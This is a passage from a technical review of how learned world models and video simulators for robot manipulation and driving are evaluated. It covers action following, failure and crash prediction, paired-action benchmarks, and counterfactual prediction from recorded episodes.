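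In a set of more than 10,000 clips, the check for visible hands rejected 7.3%, the check for intact arms 3.5%, and the other two less than 1% each. The checks are lenient. When Chen and colleagues compared them with the majority verdict of human raters on 15 clips per check, each check accepted at least 90% of the clips that the raters passed but rejected only 50 to 80% of those they failed. The check for visible hands could also reject a correct video if the action moves a hand out of view. Running the checks on the reference videos would show how often this happens.

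Next, an inverse dynamics model estimates the position p and orientation of each hand in both videos. The distance between frame i of the generated video and frame j of the reference is

d(i, j) = √( w_p² ‖p̂ᵢ − pⱼ‖² + w_R² θᵢⱼ² )

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two orientations and the weights w_p and w_R put position and rotation on one scale, in metres. A method called dynamic time warping then pairs up the frames, keeping them in order, so that the total distance is as small as possible. The raw error is the average distance over these pairs. A hand that makes the right movement two frames late gets a low error, although a frame-by-frame comparison would count much of its path as wrong.

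The inverse dynamics model was accurate to 3.28 mm and 1.42° on the reference videos, as reported in the previous section. The raw error also agreed well with human judgement. On 40 clips, its rank correlation with people's ratings of how well the robot followed the action was −0.83 (95% interval −0.91 to −0.68).

However, the raw error covers only the hands' positions and orientations, not the gripper's opening or any object. Chen and colleagues give an example of a false success in which a model showed a cup being lifted and poured while the real cup stayed put. This mistake would raise the error only if the hands' path was also wrong.

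These are the results for the six models trained only on expert demonstrations:

| Model | Raw error (m) | Videos that pass the visual checks | Error with penalty (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.0190 | 87.09% | 0.0551 |
| DreamDojo | 0.0210 | 96.29% | 0.0313 |
| CtrlWorld | 0.0266 | 95.83% | 0.0379 |
| LingBotVA | 0.0473 | 95.60% | 0.0572 |
| Motus | 0.0548 | 91.94% | 0.0708 |
| Cosmos3 | 0.0572 | 82.51% | 0.0989 |

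All six simulators did worse on off-expert actions than on expert ones, which a test on expert actions alone would not have shown. The raw error rose by 0.010 to 0.035 m, the share of videos that failed a visual check rose by 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points, and the error with penalty rose by 0.022 to 0.048 m.

### How the penalty decides the ranking

In the last column of the table, each video that fails a visual check gets a fixed penalty κ in place of its error. Cosmos-Predict2.5 has the lowest raw error of the six but falls to third with the penalty, behind DreamDojo and CtrlWorld.

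The paper's appendix sets κ at 0.3, as if the hand had been 30 cm out of place throughout the video. The published averages imply the same value. If the videos that pass have about the same raw error as the whole set, then for Cosmos-Predict2.5

0.0551 ≈ 0.871 × 0.0190 + 0.129 × κ

which gives κ ≈ 0.30. The figures for CtrlWorld also give about 0.30.

By the same approximation, the ranking depends on the size of the penalty. Cosmos-Predict2.5 would rank first with a penalty below about 0.04, second to DreamDojo between 0.04 and 0.10, and behind both DreamDojo and CtrlWorld above 0.10.

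The right penalty for broken videos depends on how people use the simulator. Someone who reviews the videos can discard broken ones and rely on the rest, so the raw error matters more. In a closed loop, the policy must act on what the simulator shows, and a vanished arm can ruin the rest of the rollout. The raw error of a broken video can also be unreliable, because the inverse dynamics model may fill in the usual motion when the arm is missing. Chen and colleagues publish the raw error and the pass rate alongside the combined score, so readers can apply their own penalty.

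### A second benchmark with the same pattern

The raw error in WorldEcho does not account for how far the hand moves. A model that is always 10% off would have a larger error on larger movements, so part of the rise in error on off-expert actions might occur only because those actions involve more motion.

Co, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSimProbe*, used a measure that largely avoids this problem. They replayed actions from one task in the starting scene of another and compared the motion of each pixel on the robot's arm, known as optical flow, with that in the generated video:

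score = 100 · max(0, 1 − E/R)

E is the error in the motion and R is the size of the true motion, with a minimum value to limit noise. An arm that stays still when it should move scores 0, however far it should have moved. All six models in the test scored lower as the action became less typical of the scene, with an average rank correlation of −0.43. Larger movements are therefore probably not the whole explanation. The two benchmarks share several authors and both use RoboTwin, so they are not fully independent.

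Co and colleagues also found that an inverse dynamics model they tested was less accurate on unfamiliar actions. On correct replay videos, its error was 3.1 times as high for actions from a partly trained policy as for expert actions, and 5.6 times as high for actions from another task. On generated videos of such unfamiliar actions, its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.28, compared with 0.75 for optical flow. Such errors probably don't explain the results in WorldEcho, because the estimator's average error of 3.28 mm already includes off-expert videos and the raw error rose by at least 10 mm. But that average comes from clean reference videos, and the estimator may be less accurate on generated ones.

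Altering an action by increasing amounts until the attempt fails gives a more concrete measure of weak response. In one block-stacking task, the true attempt failed once the perturbation reached 0.05 and kept failing as it grew. In LingBot-VA's predictions, the attempt did not fail consistently until the perturbation reached 0.374, and in Cosmos3 Nano's not until 1.78, about 36 times the true threshold. A policy evaluated in either model would seem far more tolerant of errors than it is.

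WorldSimProbe also tests interactions with objects, using a vision-language model to classify each generated video as one of eight interactions, such as pushing, pulling, tapping or dropping. Averaged over the eight, the classification matched the true interaction only 18 to 22% of the time, depending on the simulator, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The simulators did best on taps, at 41 to 57%, and almost never produced a recognisable shake.

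### Thirteen futures for one moment of driving

*BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) applied the idea to CARLA, an open driving simulator. An expert driver program with access to the simulator's internal information drives a route. Just before the expert reacts to a hazard, the researchers make the car accelerate, brake, steer left or steer right, each at three strengths. After 2.5 seconds, the expert takes over again. The dataset has 606 such moments, each with one history and thirteen recorded futures, for a total of 7,878 trajectories.

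The researchers did not save and restore CARLA's full state. They reran each route from the beginning with the same settings and random seed, so other cars could be in slightly different places when the intervention began. They call the result a "matched intervention rollout" to avoid claiming an exact reset, and they checked the match in two ways:

- They compared the car's position, speed and controls before the intervention, along with the available data on other road users, with those in the original drive. Of the test pairs, 94.56% were close enough, short of the 98% they had aimed for. They kept only moments for which all twelve reruns passed.
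- They trained classifiers to guess the coming intervention from the seconds before it. If the reruns had differed systematically, the classifiers could have used those differences. Their accuracy was 7.7 to 8.0%, against 7.7% for chance.

Far more data was lost simply because some runs did not use the intended controls. Of the 1,751 moments with all thirteen futures, only 649 had the intended controls in every future. In some of the acceleration runs, for instance, the expert was still steering. Anyone building such a dataset should compare the commands the simulator executed with those the experiment specified.

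The researchers then trained small predictors of the car's path. The average error over 2.5 seconds was 4.90 m for a model given only the action, 4.24 m for one given only the history, and 2.20 m for one given both. On the ordinary recorded drives that Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo used, adding the action had barely improved the score. The tasks differ, but one would expect this contrast, because in BranchDrive the same history leads to thirteen different futures, so a model that ignores the action cannot do well.

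Even the best path predictor underestimated how much the consequences differ between actions. At a typical moment, the spread between its predictions for the thirteen actions was about 65% of the true spread. Like all the other trained models, it also poorly predicted the minimum time to collision, one of the most important quantities for safety.

Repeated runs are necessary to tell whether a difference between actions is larger than the variation between runs of the same action. When the researchers used this model to choose among the thirteen actions, the chosen actions left on average 3.3 cm less space to other road users than the expert's did. They could not tell whether 3.3 cm mattered, because they had never rerun the same action several times.

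### When the same action can end in several ways

A single reference is enough only if the action has a single possible outcome. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or right. If the robot goes left in the replay and right in the generated video, a direct comparison counts an error, even though the prediction may have been reasonable.

Exact resets hide some of this uncertainty. A replay restores the cup's weight along with its position, but the simulator receives only the image, which is consistent with many weights. In Subramanian's tests, the objects had one of three levels of stiffness, and classifiers trained to identify the level from images did barely better than chance. A model that predicts the average behaviour of soft and stiff objects would score worse there because it wasn't given the stiffness. A fairer reference includes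 several replays, with the hidden properties varied across the values consistent with the image.

For a simulator that outputs probabilities, *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* defines an error that uses the whole distribution:

error = average of KL( T(· | h, a) ‖ q(· | h, a) )

T is the true distribution of outcomes, q is the model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The tester chooses the histories h and actions a, so rare actions can count as much as common ones. A model whose predictions don't depend on the action cannot have zero error if the actions have different effects. If two equally frequent actions each lead with certainty to a different outcome, its error is at least one bit.

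Most video simulators produce samples rather than usable probabilities. For these, the energy distance introduced earlier works well if there are several replays: X and X′ are now predictions for an action, and Y and Y′ are replays of the same action. If there is only one replay y, the tester can use the energy score:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

A lower score is better. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the movements of wild animals, uses this score because each animal's path is a single draw from many possible paths. The score is "proper", which means that no prediction scores better than the true distribution on average over many cases.

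Suppose that the robot passes the obstacle at −1 (left) or +1 (right) with equal probability. The expected scores for three models are:

| Prediction | Squared error | Distance | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right with equal probability | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always straight ahead, at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always left | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Squared error gives the best score to the model that drives into the obstacle. The average distance does not distinguish between the three models, and only the energy score ranks the correct one first. Another common method is to generate many videos and keep the one closest to the reference. This checks only whether some prediction comes close to the true outcome, so a model that scatters its predictions widely can also do well.

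Some of the variation comes from events unrelated to the action, such as the behaviour of other traffic. *Look Back* (2026) points out that an ordinary world model mixes an action's effect with luck when it generates each future from scratch. Using the same random seed for both replays removes much of this luck from the true change Δ, but not from the prediction, because the learned simulator draws its own random numbers. A tester therefore still needs several videos per action.

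For the cup, repetition matters most when a finger comes down on the rim. A tester could run 20 replays with slightly different weights, friction and positions, and have the simulator generate 20 videos from the matching images. If the cup tips over in 12 of the replays but only 1 of the videos, the simulator underestimates the chance of tipping, even if each video looks plausible on its own.

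## Testing actions that should fail or cause harm

Most recorded grasps succeed, and most recorded drives end without a crash. If 950 of 1,000 test grasps succeed, a simulator that shows success every time gets 95% of the outcomes right but misses all 50 failures. A simulator can have this fault even if it follows the commanded motion well, so failures need their own test actions and a separate score.

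### MiraBench: six ways to spoil a grasp

Yang and colleagues define optimism bias as the chance that the simulator shows success when the true outcome is failure:

OB = E[ Y(v̂⁻, g) | Y(v⁻, g) = 0 ]

Here g is the task's goal, v⁻ is what really follows a failing action, and v̂⁻ is the simulator's video of the same action. Y is 1 if a video shows the goal achieved and 0 otherwise. The average covers different starting scenes, goals and kinds of failure. MiraBench reports 1 − OB as a percentage called failure preservation, so a higher score is better.

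To make failing actions, Yang and colleagues took successful recordings of robot manipulation, kept the opening image and altered the motor commands in one of six ways:

| Perturbation | Change to the commands | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Left-hand commands halved from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
| Premature release | Left-hand commands cut to 2% between 40 and 80% | The object falls in mid-air |
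| Carry slip | Left-hand commands run a quarter of the clip early | The hand opens before it arrives |
| Contact oscillation | Both arms shake between 25 and 70% | No stable grasp forms |
| Wrist tilt | Both wrists turn by 0.8 radians (46°) | The grasp is misaligned |
| Approach overshoot | Left-arm commands multiplied by 1.3 | The hand misses the object |

Every task gets the weak grip, the premature release and one of the other four alterations. Yang and colleagues assume that each altered command must fail under correct physics, but nobody executed the commands to check. The assumption is safe for a hand that opens in mid-air but less safe for a tilted wrist, because the hand may still hold an apple. Four of the six alterations change only the left hand or arm, so they would have no effect in an episode where the robot works with its right.

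Six of the 12 model configurations take motor commands, and the other six take written instructions. These are their scores for completing tasks under ordinary commands and for preserving failure. "GR1" marks models trained further on recordings of the GR-1, a humanoid robot.

| Model | Input | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Motor commands | 14 | 48.7 |
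| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 92 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Motor commands | 18 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 92 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Motor commands | 68 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Motor commands | 54 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 92 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 70 | 46.2 |
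| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100 | 35.9 |

Automatic judges produced these scores. To check the judges, people annotated a set of generated videos. The paper reports 906 videos and 16,704 judgements, but its breakdown adds up to 895 videos and 11,495 judgements.

### What the failure scores measure

Optimism bias means that the simulator shows success for an action that should fail, but the automatic judge measures whether two videos end similarly. A vision-language model compares the video of the failing action with the same simulator's video of the ordinary action, using seven frames from near the end. If the object is in the same general place or state in most comparisons, the case counts as optimism bias. A simulator that leaves the apple on the table under both commands therefore counts as optimistic, although neither video shows a success. A simulator whose videos vary erratically can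 count as preserving failure even if it ignores the action.

In the main results, the original 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo probably left the object in the same wrong place in both videos. It completes only 18% of tasks under ordinary commands, so it is unlikely to show success for 87% of failing commands, as its failure preservation of 12.8 would imply.

This affects the benchmark's main finding about training. Further training on GR-1 recordings raised the 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo's task completion from 14 to 92 but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7 to 23.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on successes improves ordinary execution without teaching the model to represent failure. After the training, low failure preservation does mostly mean false success, because the model's ordinary videos usually end with the task done, and so do videos that end like them. Before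 the training, the model rarely completed the task even in ordinary videos, so its higher score may reflect erratic videos rather than a correct response to the failing commands.

The samples are also small. All but one of the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 failing actions per model. If so, the drop from 48.7 to 23.1 is from 19 cases to 9. Chance would seldom produce a drop this large (p < 0.05), but the size of the effect is uncertain. The same training left the 14-billion-parameter version's score at 12.8.

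Models that take text average 52 on failures, against 22 for those that take motor commands, but the text models have an advantage because their instructions name the failure. In one prompt, the robot "releases its grip prematurely" on the way to the crate. A model can depict that without predicting what happens to an apple when the hand opens. Yang and colleagues tested only one model both ways, Cosmos-GR1 14B. It scored 15.4 with motor commands and 30.8 with text, a difference of about six cases that could be chance. Kling completed every ordinary task but scored only 35.9 on failures, even though its instructions described them.

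Wan 2.1 has the highest failure preservation, but this may be weak evidence that it models physics well. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which its ordinary video already failed completely, so there was no success to carry over. The judge's accuracy also varies by model. It agreed with human annotators on 87.8% of 294 cases overall but caught only a third of the biased cases from Happy Horse, so that model's score of 56.4 is probably too generous.

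A pilot study with human annotators can't resolve these doubts, because its reported figures conflict. Happy Horse's bias rate is 35.7% in the table but 62.1% in the text, and Wan 2.1's is 50.0% in the table but 3.4% in an appendix. The main results are safer to read as a measure of how often a failing command changed the way the video ended. Even read that way, they are poor for the models that take motor commands. For five of the six, the video ended with the object in much the same state in more than three quarters of cases.

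### Crashes missing from the prediction

Driving data have a similar gap because drivers avoid harm in nearly all the dangerous situations recorded. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests what simulators learn from such data, using 100 dashcam videos of real accidents that involved the recording car. Prediction starts about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before impact. Each simulator receives the image at that moment and the car's actual path, but nothing about how other road users will move. People then judged whether each generated video showed a collision, without knowing which simulator had made it.

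The study compares Vista and GEM, two existing driving simulators, with a new "neutral world model". The researchers trained the new model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and accident video, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. (The training data for ReSim, another driving simulator, also includes non-expert driving.) To check for false alarms, the researchers ran Vista, GEM and the new model on 50 uneventful clips from the same accident collection.

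| Model | Collision shown, 0.5 s before a real one | Collision shown on uneventful clips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% |

Vista and GEM showed few collisions from any of the four starting points. On 100 clips from nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary city driving, no model showed false collisions in more than 1% of them.

An average score could rank these models in the wrong order. If 5% of test drives ended in a crash and the rates in the table held, Vista would get 93.6% of outcomes right and the neutral model 91.7%. Although Vista misses nine in ten crashes, it would score higher until crashes made up about 7% of the test.

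The researchers also classified how the collisions disappeared. With both Vista and GEM, the most common cause was the recording car leaving the path it had been given, for instance by stopping short of the impact, which is a failure of action following. In another common pattern, the gap between the vehicles stopped closing or the whole scene froze. These two patterns accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes. In other clips, the second vehicle changed course or speed, or vanished. In one example, a van crosses the car's path and the two collide. Vista made the van disappear, and GEM brought the car to a halt.

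The accident test doesn't show whether the neutral model responds correctly to the driver's action, because each scene comes with only one path. A simulator that showed a crash whatever the driver did would score 100%. The crash may also depend on other road users as much as on the recording car. If a van runs a red light, for example, a simulator may miss the collision because it mispredicts the van's movement.

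The recorded path may also reveal the crash. The clips appear to run at six frames a second, and the simulator receives the path as four later positions, the first about 0.8 seconds after the start. In the window that opens 0.5 seconds before impact, all four positions would come after the crash. A path that stops abruptly or veers sideways would then strongly suggest a collision, and a model trained on accident videos could have learned to use that cue. The neutral model had also trained on other videos from the same collection. It probably does not simply associate such footage with crashes, because it produced only four false collisions in 50 clips (8%), but that rate has a wide margin of error.

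### Choosing between two paths

Two further experiments in the driving study do vary the action. The first uses 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that scores a planned path from 0 to 1. In each scene, one driving policy proposed a path that scored above 0.9 and another a path that scored below 0.2. The simulator generated a video for each path. A reward formula then picked the better path based on its progress and comfort and on the clearance to other road users in the video.

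The chosen paths scored 0.637 on average with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. Since the bad paths score between 0 and 0.2, Vista must have led to the better path in roughly 58 to 66% of scenes and the neutral model in 77 to 82%, compared with 50% for random choice. The researchers selected scenes with one good path and one very bad one, so these figures don't apply to ordinary driving.

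For the other experiment, they drove a van slowly towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. At ten moments in each of six crossings, they used the simulator to help choose between driving on and braking, and counted the human driver's choice as correct. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista led to the correct choice at all 30 moments and the neutral model at 27, where all three errors were early braking. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model led to the correct choice at all 30 moments and Vista at only 9. Each set of 30 moments comes from only six crossings, so the moments are far from independent.

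Choosing to brake doesn't prove that the simulator distinguished the two actions. A simulator that showed the same collision under both would usually still lead to braking, because the reward formula gives extra credit to the slower path when the simulated drive shows a conflict ahead. One published example gives stronger evidence that the neutral model distinguished them. Driving on earned a reward of 0.06 and braking earned 0.98, and the formula allows a reward that high only if the braking video shows no near-contact. With Vista, driving on earned 0.75 and braking earned 0.59.

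### Two prompts that differ in one detail

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of such comparisons. It has 319 pairs of text prompts, and each pair shares an opening image from a real driving or robot-arm recording. The prompts in a pair differ in one physical detail and leave out the result. For example, a grey van is driving alongside the camera car, which then accelerates hard in one prompt and brakes hard in the other. Both prompts omit which vehicle ends up ahead.

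A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks each video alone and then the two together. The paired score averages four pass rates:

- **Adherence.** The two actions look different, in the direction the prompts describe.
- **Physics.** The videos agree until the action begins and then diverge plausibly.
- **Environment.** The backgrounds match.
- **Outcome.** The final states differ in the predicted way.

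None of the nine models reached 52% on the paired score. Here are the best model and the four with openly available weights:

| Model | Physics, each video alone | Physics, paired | Outcome | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 70.5 | 42.6 | 45.1 | 51.7 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.2 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 32.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 52.0 | 14.1 | 17.2 | 28.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 64.4 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 27.0 |
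| CogVideoX 1.5 | 42.5 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 22.7 |

The paired score makes weak models look better than they are. A model that produced the same video for both prompts would fail on adherence, physics and outcome but pass on environment, and so score 25%. The four open models average 28%. The outcome column is more informative because a model that ignores the prompt scores zero there.

Two videos can each look right and still fail as a pair, as Cai and colleagues stress, but this explains only a small share of the failures. Of 2,871 generated pairs, 314 passed every check on the individual videos, and about 26 of those failed on outcome. In most failing pairs, at least one video was already wrong on its own, for example because the prompted action did not take place.

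On average, the models predicted the right outcome for 40.4% of changes in force or speed, 30.9% of changes in where the action is applied, and 15.3% of changes in timing, such as closing a gripper before it reaches the object instead of after. Timing errors are a common cause of failed grasps, so a test that varied only force would miss a serious weakness.

*What-If World* is indirect evidence about simulators driven by motor commands, because its models take text and three of its six kinds of change alter the surroundings instead of the action, for example by putting ice on the road. Each prompt also gets only one video, so some differences within a pair are random. The judge agreed with people on 82.3% of decisions, close to the 84.0% on which people agreed with each other.

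### The paired failure test

These studies suggest a procedure in which every failing action has a succeeding partner from the same start. For the gripper and the cup, it would go as follows:

1. Take a starting image from a held-out recording in which the grasp succeeded.
2. Alter the grasp by increasing amounts until it fails, and run every version in a physics simulator or on a real robot.
3. Pair a version that succeeded with one that failed. The two should be as similar as possible, so that the size of the movement doesn't give the answer away.
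4. Have the learned simulator generate several videos of each action.
5. Ask judges who don't know which action they are watching whether the cup is in the gripper at the end. "Can't tell" should be a permitted answer, with its own line in the results.
6. Report missed failures, the share of failing actions that the simulator shows succeeding, together with false alarms, the share of succeeding actions that it shows failing.

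MiraBench assumes failure, whereas running the actions shows whether they fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) perturbs successful demonstrations at several strengths and runs each perturbed version to check the outcome.

The two error rates belong together because either one alone is easy to keep low. If a simulator ignores the action and shows success with probability p, it misses a share p of the failures and raises false alarms on a share 1 − p of the successes. The two rates then add up to 100%, whatever p is:

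| Simulator | Missed failures | False alarms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows success | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Never manages a successful grasp | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shows success 70% of the time, whatever the action | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Usually responds correctly | 15% | 10% | 25% |

The simulator in the second row would get a perfect score on MiraBench's formula, even though it also shows the action failing when it should work, which is a false alarm. For the driving models, the two rates at 0.5 seconds before impact add up to 93% for Vista, 90% for GEM and 22% for the neutral model. The driving clips differ in scene rather than in action, so these sums measure how well each model distinguishes dangerous scenes from safe ones.

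Some learned simulators predict a value, a number for how well an action will turn out, and need no judge. For these, *World Models Dream of Success* uses the average gap between the two actions of a pair:

gap = (1/N) Σ [ V(xᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − V(xᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ]

V is the predicted value, xᵢ is the starting situation, aᵢ⁺ is the action that succeeded and aᵢ⁻ is the one that failed. A second measure, value optimism, is the share of failing actions with a predicted value above a threshold, which was 0.5 in the simulated tasks. A model that assigns 0.9 to a good grasp and 0.8 to a bad one ranks them correctly but is optimistic about the bad one. If it assigns 0.3 to both, it isn't optimistic, but it doesn't distinguish between them. The values themselves should also be reported, because the gap can widen when failures get lower values or when successes get higher ones.

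The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how often actions fail in use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions fail, and the simulator misses 14% of failures and raises false alarms on 8% of successes. It then predicts 119 failures, of which 43 are real. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each one, but a policy that rejected every flagged action would reject 76 that would have succeeded.

Failure and harm also need separate labels. A gripper that misses a cup and closes on air has failed without damaging anything. If an arm lifts the cup but knocks over a glass with its elbow, it has completed the task and caused harm, and a judge asked only about the cup would count that video as a success.

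Detecting rare but serious errors takes many pairs. If a simulator misses none of 60 independent failures, its true miss rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 failures without a miss.

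## Asking what would have happened in a recorded episode

After an accident, an investigator may ask whether the car would still have hit the pedestrian if it had braked earlier. This question is about one recorded drive. A simulator that responds correctly to every action can still get the answer wrong, because the answer depends on what the camera recorded after the moment when the car could have braked, and simulators normally receive only what was recorded before it.

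### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. For a car approaching a side street, they look like this:

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | When recorded drivers accelerated here, how often did they have a near miss? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x), z) | If we make the car accelerate now, how likely is a near miss? |
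| Counterfactual | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | The driver kept a steady speed and a red car pulled out. Would accelerating have caused a near miss? |

Experiments answer questions at the second level but not, by themselves, at the third. As Pearl points out, nobody can give a patient a drug and then see how the same patient would have done without it. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined.

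Suppose a cup is equally likely to fall left or right, whether the gripper nudges it gently or firmly. A hidden tilt in the table determines the direction. On one kind of table, gentle and firm nudges send the cup the same way, while on another they send it opposite ways. If an experiment uses each table only once, the cup will fall left 50% of the time with either nudge on both kinds of table. But if a gentle nudge has just sent the cup left, a firm one would have sent it left on the first kind of table and right on the second. Matched replay can distinguish the two kinds because it restores the entire starting state, including the hidden tilt.

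### Abduction, action and prediction

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, formally sets out the standard three-step method for answering a counterfactual question. Suppose a car braked from 20 m/s and took 40 m to stop, and we want to know how far it would have needed from 15 m/s. The stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b is the deceleration that the road allows.

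1. **Abduction** infers the hidden conditions from what happened. Here b = 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 m/s², so the road was probably wet.
2. **Action** replaces the recorded choice with the alternative, v = 15 m/s.
3. **Prediction** works out the result under the inferred conditions: 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m.

The recipe assumes that the hidden conditions are the same in both worlds, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) notes. Without the first step, it answers only an interventional question, according to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023). If the road could equally well have been dry, with b = 8 m/s², the interventional answer is an even chance of 14 m or 22.5 m. That answer is correct for a car about to brake on an unknown road, but not for the recorded car, because its braking has already shown how slippery the road was.

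### The car that the history does not show

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, apply this distinction to driving simulators. In their main example, a car approaches an intersection, and a red car then emerges from a side street. They ask what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The usual method gives the simulator the history H, which ends before the red car emerges, and the new action a′. The counterfactual also depends on F⁺, the frames recorded after H:

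direct prediction: p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

counterfactual: p(Y under a′ | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw

Y is the resulting video, and w is the full state of the world, including whether the red car is about to move. The two lines differ only in the evidence about w.

Suppose a car pulls out in 5% of situations with this history. A perfect interventional simulator would show a car pulling out in about 5 of every 100 videos. All 100 would show the effects of the acceleration correctly, and the simulator would pass every test in the preceding sections, but about 95 would omit the red car that was in the recorded episode. A program that returned the recorded video would have the opposite problem, because it would include the red car but not the acceleration.

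The direct prediction is interventional only if the recorded drivers' actions give no information about w beyond what is in the history. Otherwise it is confounded, as described earlier. Correcting for the confounding gives the right interventional answer, but still not the counterfactual one.

Ordinary training does not ensure that the same random noise in the simulator produces the same red car under two different actions. The problem therefore remains even if one finds noise that reproduces the recording under the original action, then runs the simulator with that noise and the new action. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on exactly how the noise enters the model.

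### A benchmark with exact replays

Real driving never supplies the true counterfactual video, so Zhang and colleagues used CARLA. They scripted the movements of the camera car and one other vehicle, then ran each scene three times:

- The camera car follows its original motion and the event occurs. This is the recorded episode.
- The camera car follows the new motion and the event still occurs. This is the true counterfactual, P.
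- The camera car follows the new motion and the event does not occur, for example because the other car keeps waiting in the side street. This is the event-free reference, U.

Each run has 25 frames at ten frames a second. The first 15 are the shared history, and the simulator must predict the last ten. In the new motion, the car speeds up by 60%, slows by 60% or stops, always along its original path, so the benchmark doesn't test steering. The benchmark has 186 cases, built from 72 starting arrangements.

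The main score, the recovered fraction, measures whether a predicted video Ŷ looks more like P or U:

Δ(Ŷ) = s(Ŷ, P) − s(Ŷ, U)

recovered fraction = (Δ(Ŷ) − Δ(U)) / (Δ(P) − Δ(U))

Here s is the average similarity between matching frames, computed from the features of an image network. A copy of U scores 0, a copy of P scores 1, and a video equally similar to both scores 0.5. The second measure is the LPIPS perceptual distance between the prediction and P.

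Zhang and colleagues tested Vista, a diffusion model, and DrivingWorld, which generates images token by token. They also built a method that supplies the missing evidence without retraining either model:

1. A depth network turns the recorded frames after the history into coloured points in 3D.
2. The program projects those points into the view that the camera would have had under the new motion.
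3. The simulator fills in the parts of the scene that the recording did not show.
4. The program restores the projected pixels wherever the third step blurred them, and blends the edges.

These are the recovered fractions, using features from the image network DINOv2, with the overall LPIPS in the last row:

| Event | Vista, direct | Vista, with evidence | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with evidence |
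|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| LPIPS, all cases (lower is better) | 0.423 | 0.169 | 0.291 | 0.211 |

The side-street cases provide the clearest test because the event first becomes visible after the history ends. The braking cases are the hardest to interpret, since the car ahead also appears to grow when the camera car accelerates.

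A low score for the direct prediction may be correct. If a perfect interventional simulator produced only copies of P and U, its average score would equal the probability of the event given the history. A score of 0.29 would then be right if cars pulled out in 29% of such situations. Real scores can't be read as probabilities, because a blurred video that resembles neither reference scores about 0.5.

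The experiment also can't separate the effects of missing evidence from those of ordinary weaknesses in the models. Zhang and colleagues did not score how well the direct predictions followed the new motion, and neither model had trained on CARLA's images. The main support for the claim that direct prediction answers the wrong question is therefore mathematical.

### Where the improvement comes from

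To check that the method needs evidence from the right episode and moment, Zhang and colleagues varied the source of the projected pixels. They used a simpler version that takes pixels from one recorded frame at a time:

| Source of pixels | Vista, recovered | Vista, LPIPS | DrivingWorld, recovered | DrivingWorld, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment in the recording | 0.66 | 0.225 | 0.67 | 0.261 |
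| Five frames earlier | 0.40 | 0.276 | 0.41 | 0.323 |
| Last frame of the history | 0.35 | 0.229 | 0.36 | 0.290 |
| A similar case | 0.62 | 0.564 | 0.64 | 0.556 |
| None (direct prediction) | 0.38 | 0.419 | 0.31 | 0.291 |

Pixels from a similar case recover almost as much as the correct ones, because they also contain a car doing roughly the right thing. Only LPIPS shows that the street is wrong. But for Vista, pixels from the last frame of the history, which comes before the event, give nearly the same LPIPS as the correct ones (0.229 against 0.225). Most of Vista's improvement in LPIPS therefore seems to come from sharp pixels of the right street, not from recovering the event.

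The simulators contribute little to recovering the event, and most of the abduction happens in the geometric projection, outside the learned simulator. Scores were already 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld when the projected pixels were in place and the direct prediction filled the gaps. DrivingWorld's completion step then lowered its score to 0.52, until the last step restored the projected pixels. The method still shows that the missing evidence matters.

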